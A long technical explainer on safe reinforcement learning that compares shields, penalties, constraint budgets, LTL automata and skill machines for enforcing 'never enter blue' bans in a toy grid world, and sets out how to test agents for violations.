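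Changing the cost weights also doesn't teach the agent new routes, for the same reason that generalised policy improvement failed to find the detour. The agent needs further training before it favours the detour, so Girstl and colleagues promise quick retraining rather than zero-shot avoidance.

### Blocking the move

A shield prevents the agent from making a forbidden move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield before training starts, from a rule such as "always not blue" and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the model as a game in which the environment is an opponent trying to make the agent break the rule. A program finds all the situations in which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such situation.

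This means the shield must account for what could happen later. One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, up to 1 litre flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again.

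On the deterministic map, a shield only has to block moves onto blue. The agent then takes the detour for 1.4, even with no penalty. If someone blocks both D1 and G1, the agent waits at the start. On the balcony map, the shield must also block the move from D1 to D2, because the agent might fall. The agent then can't reach red, so it goes to green. An agent that begins at D3 has to stand still forever, at 0.1 per step, because every move from there risks a fall.

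The model can be much simpler than the real environment. It must include the labels that the rule mentions and every possible result of each action, but not the probabilities of those results. It can also leave out rewards, the position of the goal and anything else that doesn't affect safety. But if the designer forgot to model the missing railing, the shield would let the agent onto the balcony, and the agent would fall in 18.5% of runs. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the model allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) points out that a shield also can't correct a camera that mistakes a blue cell for a plain one.

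The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice. If it replaces choices, it has to stay on after training. Suppose the agent tries to step right onto blue and the shield sends it up to D1 instead. If the agent credits the resulting reward to "right", it will learn that "right" is a good way to reach red, and without the shield it will walk onto blue. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the attempted move, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy won't try it.

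### Shields that accept some risk

Blocking every action that carries any risk may leave an agent with very few actions to choose from. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a looser shield, which allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation below a threshold over a fixed number of steps.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows the move onto D2, because the agent has a 5% chance of falling on that move and, if it doesn't fall, could stay there without further risk. The shield allows the next three moves for the same reason. The agent takes all four risks and falls in 18.5% of runs. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Stricter versions keep track of the risks already taken, but they are harder to compute and may block a move because of an earlier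 risk that didn't lead to a fall.

One experiment used shields with risk thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% on a simulated delivery drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course at each step. The shields that allowed some risk let the drone fly between two buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these shields it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. The zero-risk shield made it fly around the buildings, for a lower reward. A designer who can tolerate an occasional collision would probably prefer one of the looser shields, but neither can express a rule that the drone must never collide.

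### What each method guarantees

The three methods differ most in what happens before the agent has finished learning.

| Method | During training | After training | On the balcony map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | No limit on violations | Best policy for the chosen price, if the values are accurate | Red with falls, or green |
| Budget | Usually no limit | Average violations within the budget, if training has converged | At 5%, red in 27% of runs |
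| Zero-risk shield | No violations, if the model is right | The same, as long as the shield stays on | Green |

A penalty or a budget can therefore be enough in a simulator, where falling into blue does no damage. For an agent that learns in the real world, even the first violation may be unacceptable.

Another way to keep an agent safe while it learns, besides a shield, is to start from a cautious policy that is already known to work, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The agent explores while its model of the environment indicates that this is safe, and otherwise falls back on the cautious policy. They prove that this method is safe throughout learning. On the balcony map, the fallback could be "go to green", but somebody would have to supply it.

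Other researchers let the agent learn what to do in an emergency. In a grid world with random moves, the method in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) had a substantial chance of reaching the goal and a violation probability of exactly zero. Two constrained methods reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities. That grid had a route to the goal with no risk of violation, eight steps long if every move went as intended. The balcony map has no such route, so no method could match that result there.

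A guarantee from training may also weaken when the agent moves to a real machine. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a drone whose policy learns on a simplified model, in which the drone takes up any requested tilt at once. On the full system, a separate controller has to produce that tilt and lags behind. If the policy stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ on the simple model, then on the full system this probability is at least

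$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta v)$$

Here $e_0$ is the controller's initial error, and $v$ limits the total change in requested tilt over the run. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how slowly old errors fade and how much error each change adds, while $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's movement. For example, with $\delta = 0.05$, $L = \alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0.01$ and $v = 0.1$, the guarantee drops from 95% to 89%. If the requested tilt changed 20 times as much, as it could on a long or jerky flight, the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

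"Zero-shot" here means the policy gets no practice on the real machine. The theorem doesn't cover a policy an agent has just assembled from "red" and "not blue", unless that policy has its own safety guarantee on the simple model. *SPiDR* takes a related approach to the move from simulation to reality, training under varied simulated conditions and tightening the safety constraint to allow for the differences between them.

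None of these methods removes the conflict on the balcony. A total ban there lowers the return from 1.4 to -0.4, and the designer has to decide whether avoiding a fall in 18.5% of runs is worth that loss. Repairing the railing at all four cells would bring the return back to 1.4 with no falls, and a penalty just above 0.4 would then be enough again.

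## Writing "never" as a rule over the whole run

Penalties, budgets and shields all need something that registers an entry into blue. A designer using linear temporal logic (LTL) writes the ban as a formula, such as "G not-blue". A program then turns the formula into a small machine that follows the run and records whether the agent has broken the rule. If the agent can see this record, it can learn to distinguish reaching red by the detour from reaching red through blue.

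### From a formula to a machine

The machine takes its input from a labelling function, which lists the propositions, or basic statements, that are true in each state. In the coloured world, the lists for the blue, red and green cells each contain the cell's colour, and the other eight cells have empty lists. The ban applies only to cells labelled "blue", so if the designer forgot to label a second blue cell, the agent could cross it without breaking the formula.

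The machine itself is an automaton, which has a few states and a rule for moving between them. It reads the labels of each cell the agent visits, including the start. The automaton for "never blue" has two states and begins in "clean":

| Current state | Reads "blue" | Reads anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Broken | Clean |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

"Not blue until red" needs three states and begins in "waiting":

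| Current state | Reads "blue" | Reads "red" | Reads anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Broken | Done | Waiting |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The two automata give these results on four runs:

| Run | "Never blue" | "Not blue until red" |
|---|---|---|
| Through blue to red | Broken at the second cell | Broken at the second cell |
| Detour to red | Clean throughout | Waiting for six cells, then done |
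| To green | Clean throughout | Waiting throughout |
| Detour to red, then on to blue | Clean for seven cells, then broken | Waiting for six cells, then done |

LTL formulas describe runs that never end, so the usual choice is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here the accepting states are "clean" and "done". If a run ends, one can treat its last label as repeating forever. The walk to green then satisfies "never blue" but not "not blue until red".

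### Adding the machine to the state

An agent standing on red can't tell from its position whether it crossed blue on the way. The standard solution is to make the automaton's state part of what the agent sees. This combination is called a product, and in the coloured world it has 22 pairs of a cell and a record. One pair, blue with a clean record, can never occur. A program doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can update the automaton after each step.

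A reward for endings can now express the ban. Suppose ending in red with a clean record gives 2 and every other ending gives -0.1. The short route returns -0.3 and the detour still returns 1.4, so the agent takes the detour.

The record never returns to "clean". If the agent slips onto blue once, it gets no further penalty for entering blue again, so it will stop there. A designer who cares about the number of entries needs a counter or a penalty for each entry. The agent still enters blue if someone blocks G1 and D1, because waiting carries a penalty of 0.1 per step.

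*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses different rewards. The agent gets 1 for completing a training task, -1 for breaking the task's rule, which also ends the run, and 0 otherwise. If both exits were blocked, an agent with these rewards would wait at the start, since 0 is better than -1.

Most such work aims to maximise the probability that the run satisfies the formula, which can lead to more risk than a designer expects. On the balcony map from the discussion of penalties, an agent told to "reach red and never enter blue" succeeds 81.5% of the time if it uses the balcony. If it goes to green or stands still, it never succeeds. It should therefore use the balcony, even if it had a 50% chance of falling at each of the four cells and so succeeded only 6% of the time. Under the formula, falling into blue and failing to reach red are equally bad. A reward of -1 for violations makes falling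 worse. Without discounting, the agent would then risk the balcony only if it were more likely to succeed than to fall.

### What a finite run can prove

"Never blue" is a safety property, like mutual exclusion. "Eventually red" is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider defined in 1985 as one that any finite run could still go on to satisfy. The two kinds of property leave different things unproved:

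| Rule | Can a finite run prove success? | Can a finite run prove failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Never blue | No | Yes, by entering blue |
| Eventually red | Yes, by reaching red | No |
| Not blue until red | Yes, by reaching red first | Yes, by entering blue first, but not by waiting |
| No blue in the first ten steps | Yes, after ten steps | Yes, by entering blue in time |

A thousand steps without blue therefore prove only that a robot hasn't broken the ban yet, not that it will keep it. This problem isn't visible in the coloured world because nothing can happen after a run ends.

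The same asymmetry affects training. Some agents use progression, which rewrites the formula after every step to contain only what remains to be done. After the detour, "eventually red and never blue" shrinks to "never blue". It stays that way as long as the agent avoids blue, and never becomes "true". Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, point out that an agent trained this way never gets a positive reward for such a formula.

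A Büchi automaton avoids this, because the agent can get a reward every time it visits an accepting state. For "never blue", that means a reward at every step without blue. Those rewards need a discount to keep their total finite, and the discount weakens the ban. With the factor of 0.94 that Jackermeier and Abate used in a grid world, a violation 75 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The agent would still avoid blue when it got close, but would have little reason to reject a route that made a violation unavoidable much later.

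### When the task is over

Pannacci and colleagues limit their agent to co-safe formulas, which a finite run can satisfy no matter what happens afterwards. They acknowledge that a permanent ban isn't co-safe. Their "global avoidance" tasks instead use chains of "until" like the one for the egg, pickaxe and door, so the ban ends when the task does.

Suppose an agent in the coloured world has followed "not blue until red" and is then told to go to green. If the new instruction doesn't repeat the ban, the agent will go back through blue, because that route takes five moves and the route around blue takes nine. The ban also doesn't apply while the agent waits for the new instruction. Training doesn't cover this wait, because Pannacci and colleagues end each training run as soon as the agent completes or breaks its task. A designer who wants the ban to last could keep the two-state automaton running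 across tasks without resetting it, or leave a shield on.

Their agent saw only images, so it also had to learn labels, such as which picture meant "lava", from its rewards. It learned these labels faster on avoidance tasks, because every violation gave it a reward of -1. The agent therefore found out what the ban covered partly by breaking it, which would be unacceptable outside a simulator.

In their grid world, the average return on avoidance tasks was 0.99 out of a possible 1, but it fell to 0.77 on tasks longer than any in training. A violation gives -1 and an unfinished run gives 0, so a return of 0.77 could mean anything from no violations and 23% unfinished runs to violations in about 12% of runs. In a second environment, where the agent moved continuously among coloured circles, none of the methods learned the avoidance tasks even when given the correct labels, although they did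 well there on tasks without a ban.

### Skill Machines

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) makes the original task algebra express avoidance by changing what counts as an ending. A constraint is a proposition that should stay true, or stay false, while the agent does one part of a task. The agent keeps a list of the constraints it has broken. If "blue" is a constraint and the agent steps onto blue, the program adds "blue" to the list. The goal the agent reaches at the end consists of the labels of the final cell plus everything on the list.

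An agent that begins at the start of the coloured world now has five possible endings instead of three:

| Ending | Moves | Return if it pays 2 | Wanted by "red and not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, crossed | 1 | 1.9 | No |
| Red, crossed | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| Green, not crossed | 3 | 1.7 | No |
| Green, crossed | 5 | 1.5 | No |
| Red, not crossed | 6 | 1.4 | Yes |

"Crossed" is now an ordinary task. Three of these endings satisfy it, and the other two satisfy its complement. Only the last row satisfies "red and not crossed", so the agent takes the detour. The formula for "not" is the same as in the earlier case, where the agent went through blue.

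This should also prevent the deadlock between separately trained bans, because the list makes "crossed neither blue nor purple" part of a single ending. If the agent came across that ending in training, it has one value function for reaching it and one route to follow.

In the published algorithm, the agent learns only the universal and empty functions and copies slices from them, so it doesn't have to train each ban separately. The goal-set method of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof makes the combinations faster to compute. However, each constraint doubles the number of possible lists. With the five constraints that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used in their video game, there are 32 times as many combinations of state and list as there are states.

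For a longer task, a program converts the formula into a reward machine, which is an automaton with a reward for finishing. It plans over this machine to find which step leads towards the end and which steps lead to failure, and then writes an expression for the agent to follow in each state. The automaton with these expressions is called a skill machine.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent will complete the task and keep its constraints if every condition named in the machine is achievable from every state of the environment. They also tested cases where this isn't true. In an office grid, they turned one of the coffee machines into a trap that the agent couldn't leave. When the agent started near the trap, it failed to deliver coffee because it went to the nearest machine. On another task, it chose a step that required it to be in two places at once, and failed completely.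 Further training solved both tasks, but the agent was no longer solving them zero-shot.

The ordinary office had four tasks, including delivering coffee and patrolling four rooms, all with the rule "never break a decoration". After 100,000 steps of training on the basic skills, the agent performed nearly optimally on all four without further learning. Ordinary Q-learning failed on the longest task even with 400,000 steps for each experiment. The researchers reported average reward over 60 training runs, but not how many decorations the agent broke. They made the agent act at random 10% of the time during these evaluations, so some breakages may have resulted from random actions.

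In the video game, where a neural network estimated the values, the agent was close to optimal on average but sometimes failed on the hardest tasks. One of these was to collect blue objects or squares but never blue squares. In Safety Gym, a simulator with continuous movement, the agent had to visit buttons and a cylinder while staying out of blue regions. The published evidence there is a set of sample paths, which show that the method can work but not how often.

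### Agents that follow unseen formulas

Other agents learn a single policy that takes the instruction as an input. Jackermeier and Abate train theirs on random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid. When the agent gets a new formula, a program builds the automaton, searches it for paths that satisfy the formula, and turns each path into such a sequence. The agent follows the sequence with the highest value under its value function.

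DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on 16 formulas it had not seen in training. A separate test shows why the choice of sequence matters for bans. The agent had to stay out of blue until it reached green or yellow, in a layout where yellow was the safer choice. DeepLTL completed the whole task in 79.6% of runs, compared with 9.2% for an earlier agent that ignored the ban when choosing between green and yellow.

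*One Subgoal at a Time* reports violations separately from success for its own agent, GenZ-LTL, and for earlier agents. The table gives results for one of the more complex formulas, in a simulated world where a robot drives among coloured zones. Among the earlier agents, LTL2Action uses progression, and RAD-embeddings gives its policy a summary of the whole automaton.

| Agent | Success | Violation | Neither |
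|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 8% | 49% | 43% |
| RAD-embeddings | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| DeepLTL | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| GenZ-LTL | 97% | 1% | 2% |

DeepLTL finished more tasks than RAD-embeddings but broke the rule six times as often. A designer who needs a ban might reasonably prefer RAD-embeddings.

Violations were more common in long runs. Agents had to obey a permanent ban, such as never entering one zone while repeatedly visiting several others, in runs ten times as long as those in training. In the zone world, DeepLTL broke the ban in 13% to 39% of runs, depending on the task, and GenZ-LTL in 3% to 7%. If the risk stayed constant over time, an agent that broke the ban in 7% of these runs would break it in about half of runs ten times longer still. In a simpler grid world, GenZ-LTL had no recorded violations.

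GenZ-LTL considers only its current subgoal, which can be a weakness. Jackermeier and colleagues tested it in a world where entering a purple zone made all the green zones disappear. On three tasks that required planning ahead for this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49% to 65% of runs, compared with 92% to 94% for their own agent, StructLTL, which takes later subgoals into account. They also tested a ban that began partway through a task in a simulated warehouse, where the agent had to pick up a crate and then not put it down before reaching a certain area. StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time and DeepLTL 67%. StructLTL generally had fewer violations too, but Jackermeier and colleagues published these rates only as curves over training.

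### Learning "never" from finite experience

More training would presumably reduce these violation rates, but no fixed amount can guarantee a near-optimal policy for a permanent ban in every environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, using the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. An algorithm meets this standard if, after a limited number of samples, it has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of producing a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one. The limit may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. An LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it.

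To see why "never blue" fails, suppose an agent in a sealed room must press one of two buttons at every step. Each press of the first button opens a door to green with probability $p$, and each press of the second opens a trapdoor to blue with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that always presses the first button will never enter blue, while one that always presses the second is certain to enter it eventually. Until a door opens, the agent can only guess which button is which.

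The number of samples it needs is at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Because the agent isn't given $p$, no number of samples is guaranteed to be enough. Yang and colleagues also ran published learning algorithms on a similar problem that uses "eventually" instead of "never", and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell. They note that Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2021.

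The difficulty disappears for "no blue in the next ten steps". If $p$ is 0.001, even the wrong button breaks this rule only 1% of the time. An event too rare for the agent to notice in training is also too rare to matter much over ten steps, although it is certain to happen over an unlimited run.

The theorem covers all possible environments, so it doesn't rule out guarantees for a particular one. In the coloured world, where every action has one certain result, trying each action once in each cell reveals the whole map. Prior knowledge also helps when results are random. If the designer knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.05, the lower bound in the two-button example is only 32 samples. A shield relies on prior knowledge too.

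Another option is to change the objective. Many algorithms turn the formula into rewards with adjustable settings, such as a discount factor, but these rewards match the formula exactly only in a limit that no actual setting reaches. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls the resulting objectives proxies for the real one. The conversion can also be wrong. An early method from 2014 mistranslated formulas in some cases, and other researchers found the counterexamples only in 2019.

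A designer can also give the ban a time limit, which makes it finitary and therefore learnable. The limit must be long enough that the agent gains nothing by waiting it out. If the coloured world banned blue for only the first three steps, an agent told to reach red would stand still for three steps and then walk through blue, for a return of 1.5. The detour returns 1.4, so it is the better choice only if the ban lasts at least five steps.

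## Finding violations caused by chance and by learning errors

An agent can break a ban even when the designer has written it correctly. The agent may slip, its learned values may be wrong, or it may mistake a blue cell for a plain one in its camera image. The exact formulas for combining tasks assume none of this happens.

### When moves go astray

Suppose every move in the coloured world has a 5% chance of going in one of the other three directions. An agent walking from the start to green would enter blue in about 1.8% of runs, although blue is in the opposite direction. No policy that reaches green can enter blue less often, since the agent has to leave the start. If the chance of a wrong move is 30%, the agent enters blue in about 14% of runs.

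Random moves also weaken composition itself. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with an environment that has one starting state and a separate action for every set of goals. Each action takes the agent to one of the goals in its set, all equally likely, and costs $0.5/k^2$, where $k$ is the size of the set. Ending in a wanted goal pays 1 and any other ending pays 0. (The published definition prints the cost as a positive reward, but the proof subtracts it.)

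With three colours, this is a room with seven buttons. The table shows the average return from three of them on three tasks:

| Where the button sends the agent | Cost | "Red" | "Not blue" | "Any colour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red or green | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Red, green or blue | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.611 | 0.944 |

Each task has a different best button, and the same is true of all seven non-empty goal sets.

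An agent with extended value functions has learned only to aim for one goal at a time. It presses the red button when aiming for red and the green button when aiming for green. The red-or-green button is worse for either goal because it misses half the time. On "not blue", the agent therefore gets 0.5 instead of a possible 0.875. It still never ends in blue, so in this room it loses reward without disobeying the instruction.

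With 16 goals there are 65,535 non-empty goal sets, and an agent that picks among a small number of stored policies can't be optimal for all of them. The two functions that are enough on a deterministic map are no longer enough. However, the proof describes a worst case with as many actions as goal sets, whereas the agent in a grid has five actions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also note that a small number of policies is enough in some special random environments.

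One would like to know how much an ordinary environment loses, but the published bounds are too loose to show it. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* limits how far a composed policy can fall short, and Nangue Tasse sets out the proof in his thesis. If the agent has the right expression for the task, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,(m\,\Delta + \epsilon)$$

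Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two terminal rewards and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the composed values. The number $m$ is 0 if the task has exactly one wanted goal and 1 otherwise.

For "not blue", which has two wanted goals, the bound on the shortfall is 20 × 2.1 = 42 with a discount factor of 0.9 and perfectly accurate values. Returns in the coloured world would then lie between -1 and 2, so no policy could lose more than 3 anyway. The bound is more useful for a task with a single wanted goal, such as "red and not blue", where errors of 0.05 allow a shortfall of up to 1. With deterministic moves, the composed values of a correct expression are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, however many goals it has.

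Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also measured the effect of slips. They retrained all the value functions at slip probabilities from 0 to 0.5, then tested both the original algebra and their own goal-set method, which copies slices from two functions. In the grid with 16 goals, they ran each of 682 tasks 200 times, for up to 100 steps per run. When slips were rare, both methods stayed close to the best possible return. As slips became more common, both fell below it, and the original algebra fell further.

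This fits an earlier test by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who added slips to their four-room grid and found that composed policies were still optimal or nearly optimal. In the newer paper's four-goal grid, the two methods also hardly differed until the slip probability rose above 0.1.

### How errors grow under "not"

Learned values are estimates, and their errors affect "not" more than the other operations. "Or" and "and" always return one of their inputs, but "not" combines three estimates, so all three errors can end up in the answer.

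Suppose the agent has the instruction "not blue" and is standing on the blue cell, and every estimate is wrong by 0.4 in the least helpful direction. The correct values are in brackets.

| | Stay, aiming for blue | Move on, aiming for red |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2.4 (2.0) | 1.5 (1.9) |
| Empty | 0.3 (-0.1) | -0.6 (-0.2) |
| Reach blue | 1.6 (2.0) | 0.2 (-0.2) |
| "Not blue" by adding and subtracting | 1.1 (-0.1) | 0.7 (1.9) |
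| "Not blue" by copying slices | 0.3 (-0.1) | 1.5 (1.9) |

The agent that adds and subtracts stops in blue, while the agent that copies slices moves on to red because each of its values contains only one error.

In general, the correct values for red and blue differ by 2. If every estimate may be wrong by up to $e$, adding and subtracting estimates can raise blue and lower red by $3e$ each, so blue can overtake red when $6e > 2$, or $e > 1/3$. With copied slices, the gap closes by at most $2e$, so blue can overtake red only when $e > 1$.

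Errors will rarely all shift the result in the wrong direction. If they were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, blue would overtake red about 5% of the time with the original formula and 0.2% of the time with copied slices. The functions may also share errors. If all three overestimate the route to red by 0.4, the subtraction cancels one of the errors and the result is off by only 0.4, the same as with a copied slice.

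The worst case doesn't exceed $3e$, however many "not"s an expression contains. The formula turns "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B" even when the estimates are wrong, so the agent's values for any expression are the same as if each "not" applied to a single task. But with more "not"s, more of the values being compared contain three errors.

The slip experiment gives some evidence of this. The next table shows how much more return the goal-set method earned than the original algebra when there were 16 goals, grouped by the share of negated terms in the expression.

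| Share of terms with "not" | Observations | Slip 0.1 | Slip 0.3 | Slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-20% | 5 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 20-40% | 146 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.509 |
| 40-60% | 1,497 | 0.012 | 0.106 | 0.846 |
| 60-80% | 184 | 0.038 | 0.226 | 1.343 |
| 80-100% | 7 | 0.039 | 0.301 | 2.343 |

At a slip probability of 0.5, the gap rises steadily with the share of "not"s. The top and bottom rows have very few observations, but the middle three show the same trend. Slips probably matter here partly because they make the learned values noisier.

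These are differences in return, so they don't show how often an agent ended in a goal that "not" had excluded. Ending in the wrong goal instead of the right one lowers the return by 2.1. An average gap of 2.3 means the original algebra's runs must also have taken longer, and some may never have finished.

The goal-set method lost its advantage in the video game, where a neural network estimated the values. Both methods earned nearly the same return at every slip probability, and both stayed below the best possible return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had expected errors from neural networks to be much larger than errors from breaking assumptions, for example with random moves. But the five tasks contained only one "not" in total, so the game was a weak test of negation.

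The size of the penalty also affects how large learning errors can be before the agent breaks a ban. Under the minimum-violation rewards, the detour to red is worth only 0.5 more than the route through blue, so errors above 0.25 can make the agent go through blue. With a separately trained ban on blue, the first step of the detour was worth 7.7 more than the step onto blue, so errors would have to exceed 3.85 to reverse that order. Larger penalties may also increase the errors, but probably by less than this 15-fold increase in the difference in value.

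### When the detector misses blue

Leahy and colleagues' bans depend on correct labels for every state, and a real robot has to get those labels from a detector. If a blue cell lies in deep shadow and the detector never recognises it as blue, the agent gets no penalty there and has no reason to avoid it. The agent may cross that cell on every run, and a log that uses the same detector will record none of these crossings as violations.

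Occasional random misses do less harm during training. If the designer sets the penalty for entering blue at 10 and the detector detects only one entry in ten, the average penalty is still 1, more than the 0.4 needed to make the agent take the detour to red. However, the misses distort the log. A detector that misses 30% of entries would record a true violation rate of 10% as 7%.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the detector wrongly reports blue at D3, both routes to red seem to break the ban, and the agent may settle for green unnecessarily.

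The log should therefore get its labels from a separate source, such as the map in a simulator or, with a real robot, a person who checks a sample of the video. The log should also record how long the agent spends in blue. The labels that a run registers in the scheme of Leahy and colleagues don't show this, and a run that begins on blue registers no entry.

### Setting up the test

Many of the failures in the coloured world would pass a test that checked only where the agent finished. A better procedure has five parts:

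1. Count every entry into blue as well as the ending. An agent that walks through blue to red has ended in the right place for "not blue", so only the count shows that it broke a ban.
2. Log the entries separately from the reward. The run through blue to red earns more than the run to green, so a ranking by reward puts the violation first.
3. Vary the layouts and starting cells so that the shortest way often crosses blue. An agent going from the start to green keeps off blue whether or not it has learned the ban.
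4. Add an outcome that nobody listed, such as the stairwell at D1, and have the program evaluate the expression again.
5. Combine several bans, and set a step limit so that an agent that loops for ever counts as unfinished, not as obedient.

For the last part, the grids that Leahy and colleagues built to make their agent loop are a good model. In the first grid, the agent could reach the goal from anywhere without touching another label. The second grid differed only in one extra cell, labelled E, which blocked some of those routes, and an agent that combined separately trained bans got stuck. Changing a layout one cell at a time can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't appear in the original layout.

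The tester should also choose expressions deliberately, because random sampling will rarely include the tasks that depend most on negation. In the slip experiment, only 7 of 1,839 observations came from expressions in which at least 80% of the terms had a "not".

When the agent enters blue, the tester can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. If the entries stop when the tester switches off slips, chance caused them. If they stop when exact values replace the learned ones on a small map, learning errors caused them. If they stop when labels from the true map replace the detector's labels, the detector caused them. An agent that still enters blue after all three changes is probably doing what its task allows, as with the complement of "reach blue". Leahy and colleagues point out that a designer can also inspect each base policy separately and train a weak one for longer.

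### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without entering blue. If its true violation rate were $q$, the chance of this would be $(1-q)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1%, so at 95% confidence a rate of up to about 1% is still possible. At 1,000 runs a day, a 1% rate would mean on average about 10 violations daily.

For $n$ clean runs, the limit is

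$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30.

| Clean runs | Violation rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The robot arm of Haarnoja and colleagues avoided its obstacle in all 10 runs, but at 95% confidence its true collision rate could still be as high as 26%. With 300 runs and no violations, the upper limit falls to 1%. A single violation in those 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%. If the detector misses 30% of violations, the limit is 1.4% even when it records none in 300 runs.

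Three hundred runs are enough to detect the slips on the way to green. An agent that enters blue in 1.8% of runs would complete 300 runs without a violation only about once in 200 attempts. But an agent with a violation rate of 0.1% would complete them without a violation 74% of the time.

The runs also have to be independent. On a map without slips, an agent with a fixed policy does the same thing every time it starts from the same cell, so 300 repetitions reveal no more than one. The designer can test every case once instead of using statistics. The coloured world has 11 starting cells and eight tasks, so this takes 88 runs.

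With random layouts, the limit applies only to the mix of layouts the designer tested. If the 300 runs cover 30 layouts equally, each layout gets 10 runs, and the violation rate on any one of them could still be 26%. Layouts the designer picked to provoke failures are good for finding them, but estimating how often failures will happen in ordinary use requires a separate random sample of the conditions the agent will meet.

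Retraining adds another source of chance, because two agents trained in the same way can have different errors. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof averaged their slip results over three training runs, which is common in this field. If three trained agents all passed a test, up to 63% of training runs could still produce an agent that fails it. To bring that limit below 10%, 29 agents would all have to pass. A designer who will deploy a single agent can avoid this problem by testing that agent and not retraining it afterwards.
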